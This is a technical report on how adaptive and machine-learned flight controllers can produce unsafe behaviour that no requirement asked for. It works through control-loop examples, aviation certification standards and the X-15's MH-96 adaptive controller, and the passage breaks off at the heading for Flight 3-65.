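# Unintended functionality in adaptive and learned flight control, and how to rule it out

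## Background: feedback, adaptation and aircraft certification

Adaptive flight controllers change their own parameters in flight according to how the aircraft responds. In learned flight control, a training procedure rather than an engineer sets the parameters of a component, usually a neural network. The two overlap, since an adaptive controller may contain a network that keeps training in flight. Engineers want such components for aircraft whose behaviour changes greatly with speed and altitude, and for tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

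A component of either sort can meet its specification and still, in combination with the actuators, airframe and pilot, contribute to behaviour that no requirement asked for. This report calls such behaviour unintended functionality when it can affect safety. The concern is an old one in flight control. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* begins a list of obstacles to certifying these controllers with the crash of the X-15 rocket plane, which killed its pilot. Understanding how such behaviour can arise requires a little control theory.

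### A pitch-rate loop

Pitch rate is the speed at which an aircraft's nose rises or falls. If the pilot uses the stick to request 3 degrees per second and a gyroscope measures 1, the controller subtracts the measured rate from the requested rate to get an error of 2. It then multiplies the error by a number called the gain. With a gain of 1.5, the controller commands the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail, to move by 3 degrees. The aircraft pitches faster, the gyroscope gives a new reading, and the controller repeats the calculation many times a second. Most real controllers also use the history of the error, so a small error that persists still produces a growing correction.

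Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. In flight control, the plant is the aircraft with its actuators and sensors. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each one's output changes the other's input. This feedback lets the controller correct for unexpected gusts. It also means that an engineer cannot predict the loop's behaviour from the controller alone.

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable. The sensor, computer and actuator each take a little time, so every correction responds to a slightly outdated error. For an oscillating signal, engineers express the delay as a fraction of a cycle, in degrees, and call it phase lag. A delay of a tenth of a second is 36 degrees of lag at one cycle per second and 90 degrees at two and a half. Once the lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, a correction meant to oppose the nose's motion reinforces it. If the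 loop also returns the oscillation at the same amplitude or larger, the oscillation persists or grows.

A crude model shows how much room there is. Let q be the pitch rate, r the commanded rate and τ the delay, and let the elevator set how quickly the pitch rate changes:

dq/dt = K · (r − q(t − τ))

K, the loop's overall gain, is the controller's gain multiplied by the elevator's effectiveness. The model leaves out the aircraft's natural damping and is stable as long as K · τ stays below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay τ of 0.1 seconds, K must stay below about 15.7 per second. If a designer picks K = 5, the gain margin is about 3.1, the factor by which the gain could rise before an oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is about 61 degrees, the extra lag the loop could absorb at the frequency where it returns an oscillation at its original size. Rushby explains that these stability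 margins are meant to cover the ways in which a particular airplane differs from the model its designers used, down to rivets, dents and paint.

Suppose the aircraft now flies twice as fast through air of the same density. The force from a given elevator deflection grows roughly with the square of the speed, so K rises from 5 to 20. This exceeds the limit, so the nose swings up and down with growing amplitude, even though the controller has no fault and has not changed.

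The model above leaves out two effects that matter for the cases in this report. The first is saturation. An elevator can move only so far and so fast. Suppose its maximum speed is 40 degrees per second. An oscillating command of 3 degrees either way, at two cycles per second, needs a peak speed of about 38 degrees per second, so the elevator keeps up. If the command doubles in size, the elevator falls behind, which adds phase lag. A loop with comfortable margins for small motions can therefore oscillate after a large one, and may settle into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a constant size. Gain and phase margins don't account for this effect because they come from linear analysis, in which doubling the input doubles the output.

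The other is structural vibration. An airframe bends, and a gyroscope bolted to it measures the bending along with the rotation. The controller moves the elevator at the vibration's frequency, and at some phase lags this adds energy to the vibration. Designers usually add a filter that cuts the gain around the bending frequency. The filter tends to add lag at lower frequencies, which reduces the phase margin for ordinary pitching.

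### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive gains

The doubling of speed shows why one fixed gain seldom suits a fast aircraft across its whole speed range. The usual remedy is gain scheduling, in which engineers work out suitable gains in advance for many flight conditions and store them in a table. The flight computer then looks them up by speed, height or similar measurements. In the example, the table would cut the controller's gain to a quarter when the speed doubles. Rushby writes that there are often as many as 30 schedules, each needing certification, with smooth blending from one to the next.

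*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes adaptive controllers from scheduled ones by their use of feedback from performance. A scheduled controller changes its gains in flight, but it takes them from a table based on analysis completed beforehand. An adaptive controller measures how well the closed loop is performing and refines its parameters accordingly, so it can respond to conditions missing from such a table, such as a damaged wing. However, its performance is harder to predict. An engineer can predict a conventional controller's performance, to some degree, from the aircraft's configuration and surroundings, but for an adaptive controller must also know what it has learned so far.

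Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the use of adaptive control in engineering to the late 1950s. They say autopilots motivated it, because constant gains could limit a high-performance aircraft to a small part of its range of speeds and altitudes. Most of the systems discussed below use one of three arrangements.

Model reference adaptive control starts from a reference model, a calculation of how the aircraft ought to respond to each command. The controller measures the tracking error e, the actual response minus the model's, and changes its own parameters to shrink it. An early recipe from 1958, which became known as the MIT rule, shows the principle:

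dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a controller parameter, say the pitch-rate gain, and k sets the speed of adaptation. If the nose responds too slowly, e is negative. Raising the gain would quicken the response, so ∂e/∂θ is positive, the right-hand side is positive, and the gain rises. But the adaptation is a second feedback loop around the first, with its own gain and lag. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule can produce instability, especially when there is enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Saturation causes a different problem, because an elevator at its limit also produces a tracking error, which no change of gain will remove. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) describes two remedies for limits on the size of the control input. One modifies the error that drives the adaptation, and the other adds a term to the reference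 model to allow for the saturation.

Identification-based control records control inputs and the motion that follows, and uses them to estimate properties of the aircraft, such as how much pitching force a degree of elevator now gives. It then calculates new gains from the estimates. Control theorists call this indirect adaptive control. They call model reference control direct because it adapts the controller's parameters without estimating the aircraft's properties first. According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), the direct kind first appeared in aircraft control, whereas the indirect kind probably came from Rudolf Kalman's 1958 work on industrial processes. Identification works only for properties that show up in the measured response. Smooth level flight reveals very little about them, so the estimates may follow sensor noise or drift away from good values. Deliberate control movements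 would supply better data but disturb the flight. Around 1960, the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict as dual control, in which the same signal has to probe the system being controlled and keep it steady.

Adaptive augmentation keeps a conventional controller and adds an adaptive one beside it. The adaptive part measures the gap between the aircraft's response and the reference model's, and adjusts only the signal it adds to the conventional command. *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) works through such a design on a model of an aircraft's pitching motion, where the control signal is the sum of a nominal part, with three fixed gains, and an adaptive part. Although the conventional controller is unchanged, its stability margins describe a loop without the adaptive signal. Rushby's objection to adaptive control in general applies especially strongly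 here, because two components share one task and may interfere with each other.

In all three designs, someone must choose how fast the controller adapts. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that in many such controllers, fast adaptation can cause violent transients and poor stability, while slow adaptation leaves the aircraft flying longer on the wrong parameters. The pilot complicates the choice because the pilot is also a controller in the loop and adjusts to what the aircraft seems to be doing. The researchers therefore want adaptation fast enough to avoid bad interactions with the pilot's inputs.

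### Learning before flight and learning in flight

Neural networks can serve in any of these roles and many others. A network consists of connected units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the most common form of training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over a large set of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the program instead tries actions and adjusts the weights to favour those that bring a higher numerical reward, without being given the correct answers.

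Safety depends on when the weights stop changing. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes this one of its guiding principles, distinguishing "learned AI", which is static in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing.

A fuel gauge is a good example of the static kind. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so the conventional design converts sensor signals to fuel levels with a very large lookup table. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates instead trained a network on data from the detailed simulation that had produced the table, then froze its weights. The network needed far less computing power, and most of the remaining safety questions were the same as for any other fixed design, but a few were new. The training data had to represent the intended behaviour completely,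 and separate data had to confirm that the network had not merely fitted its examples. The hardest question was how the network behaved between test points, since a network can match every test point and still be wrong between two of them. The developers answered it with a mathematical analysis showing that the network's output stayed within bounds between the points.

A fixed neural network that moves the elevator is part of a closed loop, unlike a fuel gauge, which only displays information. The network's outputs help determine its next inputs, and the aircraft's speed, mass and condition keep changing even though the network's weights do not.

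If the weights change in flight, the main questions are about the learning process rather than the network. They include whether the learning settles on good values soon enough to keep the aircraft safe, whether it could be fitting sensor noise, and what happens if a network that was sound at take-off has since learned something false. With a static system, the developer can put each new version through the full safety process before release. The FAA concedes that no one can do this for every version of a system that changes itself in service, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The agency suggests that this may require new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

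### What the certification standards do

These difficulties stem from an assumption in civil certification, identified by Rockwell Collins and SIFT in a study for NASA, that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before a system operates. Developers rely on two documents for much of this work. The FAA accepts both as ways of showing that an aircraft meets the regulations, but they are not laws, and developers may show this in other ways.

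ARP4754 is a guideline from the standards body SAE International for developing aircraft and their systems. Developers begin with what the aircraft must do, turn that into requirements for each system, and divide those again until they reach individual pieces of hardware and software. At each step they check that the requirements are correct and complete (validation) and that the finished system meets them (verification). The rigour depends on how much harm a failure could do, which is rated in five classes from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". Wilkinson and colleagues worked with revision A. SAE International has since published revision B, with explanations in its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026).

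DO-178C, which covers software, starts from requirements that the system process has already settled. Its aim, in Rushby's summary of the previous edition, DO-178B, is to ensure that the code implements exactly what is specified. Suppose a requirement limits the elevator command to 20 degrees. The developer must be able to trace the requirement to the lines of code that impose the limit, and trace those lines back to the requirement. A test then commands 25 degrees and checks that the output is 20. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, which is called structural coverage. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement at all. In the last case, the developer has found a possible source of unintended functionality before the software flies.

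This is a strong defence against stray code, but it does less to prevent unintended behaviour that arises from the feedback loop. Every line of the pitch-rate controller described above could trace to a requirement and pass its tests, and the nose would still oscillate at double the airspeed if nobody had written a requirement for stability at that speed. That omission has to be caught at the system level, under ARP4754. Wilkinson and colleagues reach much the same view of adaptive systems, that the software problem is mainly one of writing correct and complete requirements. Learned components make that harder because, as the European Union's aviation safety agency observes (EASA, 2026), passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe behaviour that comes from data.

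The regulations hardly use the language of control theory. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the US rules for large airplanes do not mention gain or phase margins. The rules require qualities that a test pilot can demonstrate, such as short, quick pitching oscillations dying away almost at once.

### Civil use so far

In 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that adaptive systems had "not been used in civil aviation". Their examples of adaptive controllers were military or experimental, including Boeing's Joint Direct Attack Munition guided bomb kit and a small unmanned version of the F/A-18 fighter.

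For controllers that adapt in flight, the finding probably still holds, though the evidence is indirect and consists mostly of unfinished rules. In 2024 the FAA still described systems that learn in operation as "ongoing research topics". However, it also works through project-specific papers, so it could have approved a system on special terms with little sign of this in its general guidance. In Europe, EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments. A June 2026 concept paper extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to automation with little or no human intervention, but it is still groundwork for later rules.

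Algorithms that finish learning before flight have come further. The FAA notes that the newest standards for airborne collision avoidance, ACAS X, replace hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. However, ACAS X is a warning system and does not move the aircraft's control surfaces. The target date for ED-324, a general standard for developing machine-learned aircraft equipment, has slipped. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European bodies writing it together, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the working group responsible, currently lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in the middle of 2027.

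## What counts as unintended functionality

The term comes from software certification. Under DO-178C, verification must show that the code meets its requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, shortens this to showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, served on the committee that developed the standard.

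Unintended functionality is behaviour of the built system that no requirement covers and that can affect safety. The built system includes the sensors, actuators and airframe as well as the software. Without the safety condition, the definition would include harmless effects, such as a flight computer drawing slightly more current when the pilot moves the stick.

Cofer also applies the safety condition, and counts no unintended functionality in a trained network if the system around it keeps any unexpected behavior from affecting safety. This is open to dispute, because the sentence in DO-178C concerns the executable code, and a dangerous function is still in the code even if a monitor can override it. In Cofer's usage, the same network could have unintended functionality in one aircraft and none in another with a better monitor. That seems right if the question is whether the aircraft is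 safe, although it relies heavily on the monitor.

### Neighbouring faults

Engineers usually separate unintended functionality from other faults because finding it requires different methods. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) lists three aims for verifying adaptive controllers at NASA: to ensure that the control system does not fail, that it performs its intended function, and that it does nothing unintended or undesired. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) makes a similar distinction for systems meant to prevent loss of control, which must introduce neither new malfunctions nor unintended functions.

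The requirement that limits the elevator command to 20 degrees illustrates the differences. If the motor that drives the elevator seizes, that is a hardware failure, and replacing the motor fixes it. If a programmer types 200 instead of 20, that is a coding error, and a test of the requirement will find it. If an engineer meant 20 but wrote 30 in the requirement, code that meets the requirement will allow 30. The engineer asked for that behaviour, though by mistake, so it falls outside the definition. If the elevator responds correctly but the nose takes too long to reach the requested pitch rate, the controller is performing its intended function poorly.

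Now suppose that the limit works as specified and the controller is adaptive. While the elevator sits at 20 degrees, the adaptation keeps raising the gain but cannot remove the tracking error. When the elevator comes off its limit, the gain is far too high and the nose begins to oscillate. Nothing has broken and the code matches its requirements, but those requirements do not call for an oscillation.

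This example also involves a missing requirement, since someone should have specified that adaptation stops while the elevator is at its limit. Unintended functionality is something the aircraft does, and a missing requirement can be its cause. Many cases in flight control probably involve both. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes developers who prove that their software does exactly what they designed it to do, then discover that it does not meet the real need. Jacklin writes that with conventional controllers, this usually happens because someone left out an important test condition or environment. With adaptive controllers, the developers may have only a rough idea of the requirements to begin with.

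The boundary between unintended functionality and failure is also disputed. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) reports that the aviation industry considers a product to have failed if it does not do what people intended, even if the mistake lay in writing the intention down. The industry knows of the narrower view, that a product fails only when it does not do what its specification explicitly states, but does not adopt it. An aircraft can therefore suffer a failure, in the sense that matters for a safety assessment, even when every part is healthy.

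Poor performance can also turn into unintended functionality. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that identifies a device plugged into an aircraft computer from its electrical behaviour, so that the cabin or emergency lighting can use it. Confusing one colour of LED with another is a minor inconvenience with no safety effect. If the network mistakes some other device for an LED, the system may start to drive that device and risk a fire, which the paper rates as catastrophic. Both mistakes are misclassifications, but only the second leads to dangerous behaviour that nobody requested.

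### Code, data and interaction

In the 2022 conference talk *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer says that unintended behaviour in conventional software belongs to an identifiable structure, such as particular lines of code or an element of a design model. In a trained network, it may instead come from the data.

Structural coverage can expose a forgotten maintenance routine, which the programmer can then delete. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its code does much the same arithmetic for every input, and a single camera image may exercise nearly all of it. Course slides from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly explain that the weights change while the code stays the same, and that the behaviour depends on the training examples. An unfamiliar input may produce a pattern of activations (the numbers that units pass to one another) that never arose in training,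 and Cofer warns that the output may then be dangerous.

Cofer's 2020 slides describe a taxiing example in which a network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. The team deliberately trained one network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases a monitor was needed to keep the aircraft safe. The problem lay in the choice of training images, so reading the network's code would not have revealed it. The remedy is better data or protection around the network, such as the run-time assurance in a collision-avoidance flight demonstration that Cofer's talk also covers.

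In machine learning, the data specify the behaviour, which Luettig and colleagues give as one reason why existing aerospace standards do not apply directly. This also makes it harder to tell what behaviour was intended. If someone labels a road as a runway and the network learns to find runways on roads, it has done what the data specified but violated the written requirement. The written requirement should take precedence, but it may lack detail. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a full specification of the task.

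Unintended behaviour can come from the interaction between components as well as from the code or data inside one. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the safety of an adaptive controller depends on the combination of the adaptive technique, the architecture around it and the characteristics of the aircraft. They expect more problems with aircraft whose behaviour changes rapidly or abruptly than with those whose behaviour changes slowly.

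More recent work on anomaly detection supports treating interaction separately from data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that existing detection methods are poorly suited to cases where a system's dynamics have changed but its data still follow their usual distribution, because these methods look for a shift in the data. A network that steers an aircraft, as in the FAA's 2026 runway-alignment study, is exposed to both changes in dynamics and shifts in data.

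### A loop with one step of delay

A very small example shows how interaction alone can produce unsafe behaviour. Let x be the number of degrees by which an aircraft is off its intended heading, and let u be the turn that the controller commands for the next time step. The plant obeys

x(next) = x + u

and the controller sets u = −k·x, where k is the gain. Putting the second equation into the first gives

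x(next) = x − k·x = (1 − k)·x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error shrinks toward zero if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for 0 < k < 2. At k = 1.2 the factor is −0.2, and an error of 1 degree becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008 degrees.

Now let the sensor deliver each measurement one step late. The controller still multiplies what it receives by −k, but it receives the previous error:

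x(next) = x − k·x(previous)

To see how this behaves, look for solutions in which every step multiplies the error by the same number z. Then x(next) is z·x and x(previous) is x/z, so

z·x = x − k·x/z

Multiplying by z/x and rearranging gives

z² − z + k = 0, with solutions z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

When k is between 0 and 1/4, both solutions of this equation are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the error dies away. When k is above 1/4, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, so the error oscillates. The two solutions then have equal magnitudes and multiply to k, so each has magnitude √k, and the oscillation shrinks only if k is less than 1. When k is zero or negative, one solution is at least 1, so the error does not die away. The delayed loop is therefore stable only for 0 < k < 1, half the original range.

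At k = 1.2 the magnitude is about 1.095, so the oscillation grows by nearly 10% per step, or roughly 70% over each full cycle of 5.7 steps. If the aircraft starts 1 degree off course and was also 1 degree off at the previous step, the errors from the start are 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01 and −2.55 degrees. A monitor that only checked for unusual headings would not raise an alarm for some time, because an aircraft is often a degree or two off course.

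Suppose the controller's specification is to multiply the latest reading by −1.2, and the sensor's specification permits a delay of one step. The controller works with a sensor that has no delay, and the delayed sensor works if the controller's gain is reduced to 0.8. Together they produce an oscillation, although both meet their specifications. An engineer who searched the controller's code for the cause would find only one multiplication, correctly traced to its requirement.

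### Intent, correctness and innocuity

One way to locate the fault is to use the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to be sufficient for approving a product for use on an aircraft. A working group that grew out of a 2015 FAA workshop developed them as a more flexible alternative to existing standards. Holloway's 2019 document explains them but is not official guidance.

A product has intent if the written record of what it should do is a correct and complete account of what its stakeholders need, including anything the safety assessment identifies or regulations require. It has correctness if it conforms to that record in all foreseeable operating conditions, including known abnormal ones. It has innocuity if any part the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that would compromise the safety assessment.

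Holloway gives two reasons for needing innocuity even though developers could leave out unnecessary parts. Developers may want to reuse an existing component when they need only some of what it does. They also make design decisions that create new requirements, and innocuity gives extra assurance that these do not introduce safety problems.

The delayed loop is unsafe, yet it seems to pass the innocuity test because the record lists both the controller and the sensor as required. Nobody asked for the delay, but it is a characteristic of the required sensor, so nobody can remove it as a surplus part. If a programmer had instead caused the delay by adding a smoothing filter that no requirement called for, the filter would be a surplus part.

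Holloway says the safety assessment must cover the entire implementation, because someone who examined only the unnecessary parts might overlook how they interact with the necessary ones. But the oscillation comes from two necessary parts interacting with each other.

On the most natural reading of the text, the fault lies in intent. Whoever wanted the controller surely wanted the aircraft to settle on its heading, and the record left this out. An engineer could complete the record by requiring the heading error to die away with the actual sensor fitted. The loop would then lack correctness instead, because Holloway's text requires the product to be correct as part of the integrated system, and an ordinary closed-loop test would expose the problem. This reading also fits the conventional wisdom, mentioned by Holloway, that many errors are really errors in requirements.

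But after an accident, someone can nearly always write a requirement that would have forbidden it and conclude that the intent was incomplete. A control engineer would immediately think of the missing requirement for the delayed loop, but writing a useful requirement for a structural vibration that nobody has modelled takes knowledge the developers didn't have. Developers could require that the aircraft do nothing unsafe, but no set of tests could verify this.

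On a wider reading, innocuity also rules out harm from required parts that work as specified, so the delayed loop lacks it. Daw and Holloway lean towards this reading in the examples they give in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025). They compare innocuity to the aims of SOTIF, a car-industry standard for unintended behaviour that occurs even when a system operates correctly within its design limits. For machine learning, they also use innocuity to cover whether a system stays safe when it meets inputs outside the range that developers tested. However, the paper keeps the 2019 definition, which restricts innocuity to parts that the record does not require, so the examples support the wider reading but the definition does not.

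If everything depends on intent, developers can stop once they have good reason to think the requirements are complete. Under the wider reading of innocuity, they must also argue that the assembled system will do no harm through behaviour they did not list. This is harder to show, but it is closer to what is needed for the delayed loop.

Holloway concedes that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. The evidence for sufficiency was that doubters had not yet given an example of a product that had all three and was still unfit for approval. The delayed loop would be such an example only if its record of intent were complete, and that claim is hard to defend.

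In practice, assessors can also establish one of the properties without fully demonstrating the others. Daw and Holloway cite a network that monitors battery health in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough.

### How a learned component contributes to harm

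Smith and colleagues sort the hazardous outputs of learned components into four "hazard contribution modes" by whether the output was accurate and whether the developers expected it. An output is accurate if it is close enough to a reference, which may be the true answer or the action that earns the highest reward. It is expected if it matches the performance developers saw when they validated the component. Unexpected outputs are those the developers neither anticipated nor observed, including the effects of unforeseen interactions between features of the system.

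| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to old markings that no longer define the lane, and the car drifts into the next one. |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is, and the car crosses it. |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, while the oncoming aircraft follows the rules of the air and banks right. |
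| Unexpected with error | A network misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake. |

The expected mode with error most resembles an intended function that performs poorly. The two accurate modes are easier to miss because a team that measures only accuracy will see nothing wrong. Making the network more accurate will not help with these modes.

The heading controller can show this if reinforcement learning chooses k. Suppose training takes place in a simulator without the sensor delay and rewards smaller heading errors. The best choice is then k = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. On an aircraft with the delayed sensor, k = 1 makes the magnitude of z exactly 1, so the oscillation never dies away. Starting from two readings of 1 degree, the errors go 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeat. This oscillation is unexpected and contributes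 to a hazard, even though the learning accurately found the best k for the simulator. Further training in that simulator would not change k.

Whether an output counts as expected depends partly on what the engineers knew. If they had identified sensor delay as a hazard but failed to include it in the simulator, the same oscillation would fit better under "expected and accurate". Smith and colleagues accept that the two categories differ little conceptually in how they lead to harm. The difference matters more for the remedy, because developers can put a known hazard into the training data, the reward and the tests, but for hazards they have not foreseen they must rely more on detecting trouble in operation and recovering from it.

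Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on other components and how they interact, but they leave that analysis out of their paper. An engineer could use the method to classify the delayed loop correctly once someone had discovered the oscillation, but discovering it would require analysing or testing the controller together with the late sensor and the aircraft.

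## The X-15: an adaptive controller and the aircraft it flew

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research airplane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. Its engine could take it past six times the speed of sound or above 350,000 feet, and it glided back to land about twelve minutes after release. In flight, the pressure of the oncoming air, which gives the control surfaces their force, ranged from almost nothing to about 1,900 pounds per square foot.

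In June 1959 the US Air Force ordered an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to see whether it could cope with that range. Minneapolis-Honeywell built it, and it flew on the third of the three X-15s from December 1961. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers its 65 flights, the last of which killed the pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed that last flight, which was then still the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

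### How the MH-96 set its gain

The pilot's stick moved the control surfaces' actuators directly through a mechanical linkage, as in the other two X-15s. At the same time, it sent the MH-96 an electrical signal proportional to its displacement.

The MH-96 first passed this signal through a reference model, which was a simple first-order lag:

dm/dt = (r − m) / T

Here r is the rate the pilot requests, m is the rate the model calculates, and T is half a second in pitch and about a third of a second in roll. If the pilot requests a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second, the model's rate is 1.9 after half a second and 2.85 after a second and a half. The controller subtracted the measured rate from the model's rate, multiplied the difference by a variable gain, and sent the result to a small servo that drove the main hydraulic actuators. With enough gain, the airplane would respond much like the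 model at any speed and altitude.

The adaptive part set the gain according to how close the loop was to oscillating, rather than from the tracking error, as the MIT rule does. Thompson and Welsh (1970) describe the steps in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only the parts of the servo signal at frequencies near the one at which the servo loop would become unstable. A circuit converted the filtered signal into a steady voltage proportional to the oscillation's amplitude and compared that voltage with a fixed reference. A motor then turned the gain down if the voltage was above the reference and up if it was below.

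The gain therefore rose until the loop was on the verge of instability, at what the engineers called the critical gain. If the elevator in the pitch-rate loop described earlier loses three quarters of its effectiveness in thinner air, this mechanism should raise the controller's gain fourfold and leave the overall gain K unchanged. It needs no airspeed measurements or table of gains. But Thompson and Welsh state that the aim was to run the servo loop with almost no gain margin, whereas the pitch-rate loop with K = 5 had a margin of about 3.

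The MH-96 also used its gain to turn the X-15's reaction controls on and off. These were small rocket thrusters that steered the aircraft at high altitude, where the air was too thin for its control surfaces to work. A high gain indicated thin air, so the controller turned the thrusters on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. This saved fuel and let the pilot use one stick throughout, but anything that lowered the gain could also turn the thrusters off.

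### Interactions found on the ground

Honeywell's engineers had studied the design on analog computers, and a system built on the same concepts had flown on an F-101 fighter. Several problems still appeared when engineers connected the electronics to a ground simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's cockpit, cables, linkages and actuators.

One problem came from slack in the linkages, which NASA calls lost motion. The X-15 had much more of it than the F-101, and a small servo movement could take up the slack without moving the tail. At high altitude, the gain rose to its maximum, as intended. It should have fallen during re-entry as the control surfaces became effective again, but the gain changer reduced it only when an oscillation appeared, and none appeared because the slack kept the loop open for small motions. When a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, the loop closed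 with the gain already too high. The servos then moved faster than the main actuators could follow and shook the pilot's stick through the linkage. The engineers restricted the flow of hydraulic fluid in the servos to slow them down, and made the gain drop faster once shaking began.

The main actuators could move the tail at no more than 26 degrees per second. For a surface that swings A degrees either way at f cycles per second, the highest speed is 2πfA, so the largest oscillation it can follow is

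A = 26 / (2πf)

This is 4.1 degrees at one cycle per second and 2.1 degrees at two. If the controller commands 10 degrees at one cycle per second, the surface moves constantly back and forth at full speed but reaches only 6.5 degrees either side of the middle, and its motion lags the command by about 50 degrees of phase. If the command is 20 degrees, the surface still reaches only 6.5 degrees, and the lag grows to about 71 degrees. Increasing the gain at this point therefore adds delay without adding control.

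Even after the changes, the servos could still drive the actuators to this limit. In the simulator, the airplane followed a small roll command closely, but after a large one it strayed well away from the reference model and slid sideways. This was more dangerous on the X-15 than on most aircraft because the two halves of its horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. A large pitch command could make both halves move at their maximum speed, leaving the pilot with no roll control or roll damping.

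A sharp movement of the stick could also lower the gain at the wrong moment, because it contained enough energy in the gain changer's frequency band to resemble the start of an oscillation. At altitude, the drop in gain also briefly switched off the thrusters. Engineers added another filter and a limiter to reduce the effect of large, slow stick movements, and changed the thruster logic to tolerate dips in the gain.

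The last of these problems was discovered in flight, on an X-15 without the MH-96. That aircraft's simpler stability system, which used much lower gains, made the horizontal tail resonate. The MH-96's higher gains would have made the resonance worse, so the designers added a deep notch filter, which sharply cuts the signal around the structural frequency. The filter added so much phase lag at lower frequencies that the loop developed limit cycles. To reduce this lag, the designers had to let more of the structural vibration through, and they reached an acceptable compromise only by lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

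Each of these problems depended on at least two things that were tolerable separately. The slack was a nuisance in an airplane flown by hand, and the gain changer worked when there was no slack. The notch filter worked as intended at the structural frequency. The hardware simulator found most of these interactions because it included the real linkages and actuators.

### What 65 flights showed

The MH-96 passed its acceptance tests in seven flights and, according to NASA, met every requirement in its performance specification. Nine pilots then flew it on 58 more flights. It damped out oscillations earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain systems on the other two airplanes, and one pilot valued it most for leaving him time to check his instruments. In simulator trials, it kept the airplane flyable with aerodynamic characteristics so poor that no pilot could have flown it unaided. Only two persistent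 failures affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them.

Outside the low-pressure phases of flight, the adaptive controller improved handling only slightly. Pilots gave the fixed-gain airplanes similar ratings, and Thompson and Welsh doubted that even an airplane with the X-15's performance needed adaptation. They also found that the system seldom ran at the critical gain it was designed to seek. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and stick movements put some energy into the gain changer's frequency band and usually pushed the gain too low. In one recorded case, electrical noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched to the manual thruster controls.

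Signals outside the band could instead raise the gain. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their voltage limit, which erased the small, fast oscillation on top of it. The gain changer then detected no oscillation and raised the gain. This happened on two flights in which the airplane was briefly uncontrollable in roll. On the one for which NASA published a record, the pilot had made only a modest pitch command with some roll. The pitch gain was already at its maximum and far above critical, so the command saturated the electronics and the servo loop became unstable. The oscillation grew until it reached the rate limit and sustained itself, and pitch used all of the tail's available motion, leaving none for roll.

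The mechanical linkage made this easier because it let the pilot command more than the electronics were built to handle. The limits designed into the MH-96 therefore did not constrain the airplane. NASA's engineers traced much of the trouble to the way they had "married" the new controller to an existing mechanical system.

The MH-96's ordinary autopilot functions could also work against the pilot. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) re-examines a 1962 flight on which Neil Armstrong strayed far from his planned course. Armstrong was pushing the nose down while a function that held the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) opposed his input. A fixed-gain autopilot could have done the same, so not all of the system's problems can be attributed to adaptation.

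### Flight 3-65

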